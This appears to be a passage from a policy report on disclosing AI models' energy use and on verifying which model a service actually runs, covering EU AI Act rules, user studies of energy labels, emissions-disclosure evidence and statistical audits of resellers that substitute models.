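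Converting operations to energy requires assumptions about the chips. Suppose each one performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. Training then takes about 4.4 million chip-hours and 4.4 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 400 American homes use in a year. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips costs about $9 million. Chips that did half as much useful work for the same power would double both the electricity use and the rental cost. These estimates leave out failed runs, early experiments and the energy needed to make the chips.

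Training a popular model can take less electricity than answering its users' prompts. *From Perception to Action* (Patkar, Rani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a ChatGPT prompt uses 0.30 to 0.40 watt-hours. At 0.35 watt-hours per prompt, a service answering a billion prompts a day would match the training run's 4.4 gigawatt-hours in less than two weeks.

### What the EU makes developers write down

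Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the energy figure can estimate it from the compute used. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that developers must keep this documentation up to date.

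The AI Office and national authorities can ask to see the documentation, but developers don't have to publish it. Companies that build on a model receive separate documentation under Annex XII of the EU AI Act, which covers matters such as the model's tasks and technical requirements, but not its compute or energy use. The Act also exempts many open-source models from both sets of documents, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk, so the developer of a small open-weight model may have no documentation to provide.

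Even officials may not get an energy figure. The European Commission's code of practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, has an exemption for missing energy data. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman that this exemption contradicts the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). He has a point, since a developer that knows its compute can nearly always estimate the energy.

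Compute also helps determine when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission applies those duties when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, and limits them to documenting the modification. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary, describes exceeding this threshold as an indication that the modification has significantly changed the model.

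A third of the 70-billion-parameter model's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A travel company that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of customer messages would use 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 1/15,000 of the original compute and far below the threshold. If only a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from Kimi, Anysphere would be well over the threshold and would probably have to name Kimi in the EU.

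A company often can't find out how much compute the original model took. For these cases the guidelines set fallback thresholds, and the one for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations. Suppose a company trains the same 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens. That takes 4.2 × 10²² operations, which is less than 1 percent of the original compute but more than the fallback. The company would take on a developer's duties only because it could not find or estimate the original figure. Publishing training compute could therefore change a deployer's legal position even if no user looked at the figure.

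### Why the voluntary figures don't compare

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours and caused greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. A month earlier the French developer Mistral had reported 1.14 grams for a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat.

Mistral's emissions figure is 38 times Google's, but the companies measured different things, so Mistral's model isn't necessarily 38 times as wasteful. Google reported the median across its users' prompts, while Mistral reported a figure for an answer of a fixed length. Google also took credit for clean electricity it had bought, which lowers its reported emissions but not the energy a prompt uses. Mistral published figures for emissions, water and materials but not for energy, so readers can't correct for this difference.

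Estimates for a single service can differ just as widely. Patkar and colleagues cite a blog post by OpenAI's Sam Altman for their ChatGPT estimate. *Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces*, by Starke, Dauth and colleagues, gives 2.9 watt-hours per request, at least seven times as much.

An average also hides large differences between requests. BBC Science Focus' *These are the worst ChatGPT prompts for the environment, study claims* describes a German test of 14 open models on 1,000 questions. Models that reasoned at length caused up to 50 times the emissions of those that answered briefly. When OpenAI began sending more ChatGPT questions to reasoning models in 2025, its average energy per prompt could have risen even if every model became more efficient.

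Outsiders have tried to produce comparable figures. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, founded by AI industry alumni according to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), launched a method called CLEER. The group measures open models on known hardware, matches each closed model to the open ones it most resembles in performance, and estimates the closed model's energy use from theirs. Its *CLEER Dashboard* compares all models at the same number of tokens. This is fairer than comparing Google's figure with Mistral's, but it can understate the energy use of a model that tends to give long answers.

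The dashboard's carbon figures depend heavily on where the electricity comes from. The default source is a gas generator at the data center, which emits 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, training the 70-billion-parameter model would emit about 2,800 tonnes. One of the experiments below uses 295 grams for European electricity, which would lower the total to about 1,300 tonnes. Users can change the setting, but they usually don't know which data center handles their requests.

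CLEER supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that watchdogs can often manage without a mandate. But matching models by performance can miss efficiency gains that only the developer knows about. Mandatory measurements would be better, provided every developer used the same method.

The AI Act lets the Commission set such a method so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable" (myctrl.tools, *Article 53.5*). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has consulted on how to measure energy in training and use, and on a possible public label. However, MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Act gives the Commission no legal basis to require a label. A label would therefore have to be voluntary or wait for new legislation.

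### What people do when they can see the energy use

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) tested a label much like the one the Commission is considering. They asked 365 people in Britain to choose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Among people who saw only the stars, 4.7 percent chose the three-star model. Others also saw an energy grade like those on European appliances, F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one, and 39.3 percent of them chose the three-star model.

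The effect would probably be smaller in a real product, because participants were not doing their own work, had no favorite brand, and saw the grade next to each option when they chose. But the result is much stronger than anything researchers have found for model names, which don't rank models as a grade does.

Both models were secretly GPT-4o mini, but people who chose the greener option reported lower satisfaction and quality than people who chose the other. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people had a worse experience because they expected one. Since participants picked their own model, those who chose the greener one may also have been harder to please. Either way, a deployer might hesitate to show a label that leaves some customers less happy with the same answers.

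People are much less willing to save energy when it means waiting. In *When LLMs Slow Down*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 89 computing students a working chatbot with five energy-saving modes, each slower than the last. Students preferred the fastest of these modes to the normal one in about 45 percent of interactions, but preferred the slowest, which took about ten times as long to produce each token, in less than 5 percent. About two-thirds of the students said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly.

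All the students saw carbon figures, so the study can't show how many would have chosen a slower mode without them. The savings shown were also implausibly large, and students might have cared less about realistic ones. Kim and colleagues calculated that the fastest energy-saving mode saved about 12 grams of carbon dioxide per query, or 400 times the total Google reports for a median prompt. They assumed that in normal mode four chips handled one request at a time, whereas commercial services process many requests together.

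Two small field studies followed people for longer. In Patkar and colleagues' study, 11 people used a chatbot with energy estimates and three power settings for five days, and sent 55.8 percent of their prompts on the lowest setting. The researchers estimated that this used 47 percent less energy than sending everything to the most powerful model, a saving of about 13 watt-hours per person, or roughly enough to charge a phone once. Participants did not shorten their prompts. The study had no control group, and people who never saw an energy figure might also have used a smaller model for simple questions.

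In *GPTFootprint* (2025), nine ChatGPT users spent a week using a browser extension that kept a running total of their environmental impact. Some reacted emotionally, but often they did not change their behavior because they found ChatGPT too useful.

Adding pictures to environmental disclosures can make people slightly more likely to choose low-impact AI options. Starke and colleagues asked 93 people to choose between mock-up AI options that differed in speed, quality and environmental impact. One group also saw a picture of a living, drooping or dead plant under each option. This group chose low-impact options 23.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for the group without pictures. Both groups could read the environmental impact, so the difference shows the effect of the pictures, not of disclosure itself.

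General information about AI's energy use might influence people more as voters than as customers. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 American adults. Reading a short text on the environmental costs of AI lowered participants' stated intention to use it by about 9 points on the researchers' scale, but did not clearly change their intention to buy a subscription. It also raised their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The prospect of regulation seems to have mattered to American factories.

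### What companies did when they had to publish emissions

Since 2010, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made thousands of industrial sites measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions. It published the first figures in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared these sites with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing their emissions since 2004. After publication, emissions at the American sites fell by 7.9 percent relative to the Canadian ones.

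While sites were reporting only to the EPA, their emissions did not fall significantly. This finding is less certain, because Tomar had to estimate what the sites emitted in 2008 and 2009, before they began measuring. But it is discouraging for the EU's approach to AI, in which developers also report only to officials.

Tomar found that factory managers used the figures to compare their sites with others. Sites that turned out to be dirtier than their peers later made larger cuts, and so did companies that often looked up other firms' financial reports. The effect was also stronger in states whose senators favored climate action, which suggests managers were worried about future laws. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public, so the action cycle seems to have run mainly through rival factories and politicians.

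Britain took a different approach, requiring listed companies to put their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports from 2013. The EU's carbon market had already made the emissions of many individual plants public. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) uses verified plant records from before and after the rule to compare plants owned by British listed companies with plants owned by listed companies elsewhere in the EU.

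The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in gross margins. Emissions relative to sales fell by about 10 percent, so the companies were not simply producing less. Downar and colleagues think the rule created a "pillory" by making each company's total easy to see. The American mine-safety rule also moved public records into financial reports. Downar and colleagues could not observe plants outside Europe, so they could not rule out that some companies moved emissions there.

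Other estimates for the British rule are higher. An earlier version of the study by Downar and colleagues put the fall at 14 to 18 percent, and *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) put it at about 16 percent. The published 8 percent is the safer figure because Jouvenot and Krueger relied on companies' voluntary reports and outside estimates. Their paper explains the cuts more fully, though, attributing them to pressure from large investors, competitors and other stakeholders.

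AI developers might respond less than these companies did. A cement maker can learn a lot from a rival's emissions because both make nearly the same product, but a developer that learns Google's energy per prompt can't tell whether Google has a more efficient model or users who ask easier questions. Developers also already have a strong reason to save computing, because they pay so much for it. A mandate might have more influence on where they get their electricity. Switching to a cleaner source can more than halve a model's emissions without making its answers slower or worse.

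Growth could also hide any improvement. If a developer's energy use doubles every year, growth would offset an 8 percent cut in about six weeks. The published total would keep rising, even though it would be lower than without the mandate.

California may soon provide some evidence from AI companies. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) reports that the state is making big companies, including AI firms, report their carbon emissions, though a recent Ninth Circuit ruling could make AI's full footprint harder to track. Investors could use these reports to compare companies, and researchers could look for a fall like the one in Britain. But Google's total would combine Gemini with Search and YouTube, so a hospital choosing between two models would still need energy figures for each.

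## Can anyone check that a disclosure is true?

Researchers can often tell from a service's answers whether it runs the model it names, sometimes for a few cents. Their tests work best when a company passes on a well-known model unchanged. If the company has retrained the model, as Thomson Reuters did with Qwen, a regulator who can inspect its records will usually learn more than researchers can from the answers.

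### Why a false name has to cost something

Suppose two vendors each charge hospitals $1,000 a month for an AI assistant, and both name the same expensive model. One runs that model, which costs it $400 a month. The other runs a substitute that costs $100 and keeps the extra $300. If hospitals can't tell the difference, the honest vendor gains nothing from its honesty. Once a few such cases become public, hospitals will stop paying extra based on which model a vendor names.

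In what economists call a market for lemons, only the seller knows which products are defective, as with used cars. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The reseller knows which model it runs, but the buyer sees only a name and a price. Some resellers now post "model verification passed" badges, which buyers can't verify either.

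### How an outsider tests a name

Language models answer partly at random, so a single answer proves little. But models have habits. Asked to pick a number, for example, different models favor different ones. An auditor who doubts that a service really runs Qwen can use this in three steps:

1. Ask the service to pick a number from 1 to 10, and repeat the question 50 times. Do the same with a trusted copy of Qwen.
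2. Compare the answers. Suppose the trusted copy picks 7 in 35 cases and 3 in the other 15, while the service picks 7 in 20 cases and 3 in 30.
3. Work out how often chance would produce so large a difference. Shuffle all 100 answers, deal them into two piles of 50, and repeat this thousands of times. Only about 5 deals in 1,000 would differ as much as the real answers did.

That last figure is the p-value. The auditor chooses a cutoff beforehand, often 5 percent or 1 percent, and flags the service if the p-value falls below it. With a 1 percent cutoff, the auditor will flag about one honest service in 100 by chance.

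Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this approach for language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Instead of numbers, they collected about ten continuations of each of 25 short Wikipedia passages and compared the texts position by position. In simulations with models they had altered themselves, the test typically caught the change 77.4 percent of the time.

Newer tests are cheaper. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each. Once the auditor has collected answers from the genuine model, checking a service costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For open-weight models, the auditor can run the genuine model locally. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to detect compressed models, harmful fine-tuning and complete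 substitutions.

### What the audits found

Gao's team tested companies that host Meta's Llama models. Later audits, including *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), have focused on resellers. In the table, an endpoint is one model offered by one provider.

| Audit | What the researchers tested | How many failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies | 11 (35%) |
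| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three resellers | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms | 7 (25%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 | 9 (45%), for at least one model |

These rates don't show how many companies would lie under a naming law. None of the researchers chose services at random, and a small reseller has less to lose from exposure than Airbnb does. Failing also doesn't prove that a service runs a different model. Some of the Llama hosts may have compressed the model, which means storing its parameters less precisely so that it runs more cheaply. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, a host whose endpoints all passed. The team says it did not share the results with any host before publication.)

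A low price is some reason for suspicion. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices and two of the ten that did not. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, Fang and colleagues flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive one on one. However, Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy among their 24 endpoints.

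The tests make mistakes, especially when a deployer adds its own instructions, such as a customer-support script. Fang and colleagues ran 30 trials with such instructions on services that were using the right model. The equality test from 2024 wrongly flagged 29, and the fingerprinting tool behind the 46 percent figure in the table wrongly flagged 19. Fang's own method flagged none and caught all 60 substitutions. It uses questions about obscure facts, including some that the genuine model reliably gets wrong in the same way. An independent comparison would be more convincing, but the problem is serious for any test of an Airbnb-style agent, since deployers nearly always add instructions.

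When most companies are honest, even a small error rate can make most accusations false. In a trial with models they knew, Zhang and colleagues found that their fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest services and missed 5 percent of substitutions. If a regulator used it on 1,000 companies, ten of which were lying, it would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 30 honest companies. About three-quarters of the flagged companies would be honest. A failed test is therefore a good reason to ask a company for its records, but not to fine it.

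Companies can also secretly swap models for only some requests. Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that replaced GPT-6 Astra with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test always detected a complete replacement, but it detected the swap only 77.7 percent of the time when Luna answered half of the requests, and 4 percent of the time when Luna answered a quarter.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does better for open-weight models. It first allows for the configurations that honest hosts use, then counts the answers that still look odd. With 200 requests, it detected substitution of 10 percent of responses at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9 percent of the time. But in one setting it never detected that an older Qwen model was answering a tenth of the requests. A reseller that recognizes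 an auditor's questions can also send only those to the genuine model.

### When a company retrains the model

An equality test, which checks whether two models are the same, can't confirm that Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi, because retraining changed how the model answers. The auditor has to test whether Composer 2 descends from Kimi.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one model was derived from another by examining only their outputs. They give both models the same random snippets of text and count how often both produce the same next token. They then compare the suspected derivative with unrelated models to see how much agreement to expect by coincidence. For example, if the suspect agreed with Qwen on 550 of 1,000 snippets, but with no unrelated model on more than 400, Qwen would probably be its parent.

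Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the family links the test reported were real, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of the real links. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, whereas Kimi uses 32 billion for each token. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that the test can miss a parent model after heavy fine-tuning, which is the case that matters for Thomson Reuters and Anysphere.

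Comparing the parameters themselves gives stronger evidence. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) sampled the parameters of 15 published models and compared them with eight possible parents. The tool found the right parent in all 13 cases where it was among the candidates, and made no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. However, a tool with a false-match rate of nearly 3 percent could also make no false matches in 107 comparisons.

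Heavy retraining can defeat some of these tests too. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that existing methods partly measure whether two models trained on similar text, so they can miss a parent after retraining on very different text, such as code. Its own method still found the right parent after retraining on code. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) also reports success after long fine-tuning. A parameter test might therefore link Composer 2 to Kimi, even though about three-quarters of the compute went into Anysphere's own training. But outsiders can't download Composer 2, so Anysphere or a regulator would have to run the test.

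No parameter test can detect distillation, because the new model doesn't inherit the old one's parameters.

Good evidence may not settle a dispute either. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between parameter patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying Qwen, and the analysis then disappeared from the web. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to rerun it.

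### How an honest name goes out of date

A model name that is correct when a deployer publishes it can be wrong a few days later because the supplier has changed something. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints at ten providers over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. At that rate, a company relying on ten endpoints would see about two suspected changes in four months. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, the hosting companies Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

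Checking which model a service uses can miss changes that make the service worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers that Zhang and colleagues audited, but it answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84 percent through Google. The researchers suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

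Routing causes a different problem, because one name can't describe a service that uses several models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider under heavy load may send requests to a less busy version of a model. An audit on a quiet morning could give a different result from one on a busy afternoon. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a flag. They can't say how much of this came from real changes rather than chance.

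A dated list of every model a service uses, including its backups, would stay accurate for longer than a single name, and auditors could check parts of it. In simulations, Miao and colleagues could estimate from the answers what share of requests a declared backup model had handled. Continuous monitoring is also becoming affordable. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method, demonstrated on 131 endpoints, that costs a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. The method detects that something has changed, but it can't identify which model is now running.

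### Records, audits, penalties and whistleblowers

A regulator with access to records may not need any of these statistics. Airbnb's hosting providers presumably bill it for running particular models, so an official could compare the bills with Airbnb's public statement. That would be much more reliable than waiting for a slip like the identifier in Cursor's traffic that revealed it was using Kimi.

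| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records open to a regulator | A model name that doesn't match bills or server logs | Missing or forged records | EU, for developers; China, through filing and inspections |
| Independent audits | False statements, if the auditor can see the system | Changes between audits | New York City's hiring law, but for bias rather than model names |
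| Penalties | Nothing directly, but they discourage lying | Lies that nobody discovers | EU fines; general consumer law in the US |
| Whistleblowers | Secret substitutions that employees know about | Changes at a supplier | The EU AI Office's reporting channel |

Penalties work only if companies think they might get caught. If lying saves a company *S* and the chance of getting caught is *p*, the penalty has to exceed *S*/*p* to make lying unprofitable. If a company saves $2 million by secretly using a cheaper model and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. If cheap tests and open records raised that chance to 50 percent, a penalty just over $4 million would be enough.

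The EU has the strongest combination of powers now in force. The AI Office can demand documents from developers, fine them, and evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough. But these powers cover general-purpose models and their developers, so they would not help an official check which model Airbnb's agent runs on unless Airbnb had changed the model enough to count as its developer. China combines prior approval with inspections, but an app that displays a model's filing number isn't necessarily using that model.

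The Texas bill would have opened companies' records to the attorney general. Even without such a law, officials can act against deceptive claims, so a company that falsely names its model already takes a legal risk. Saying nothing is usually safer, but a duty to name the model would remove that option, even if it created no new penalty for lying.

Regulators could also make audits much harder to fool by requiring technical cooperation. A model's answers vary because the software draws random numbers, starting from a value called a seed. *DiFR* (2025) proposes that the service and the auditor use the same seed. An auditor with a copy of the named model could then rerun a request and expect almost exactly the same answer, instead of judging whether two large sets of answers look alike. This would suit an open-weight model like Qwen. For a closed or privately retrained model, the company would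 first have to give the auditor access to a copy.
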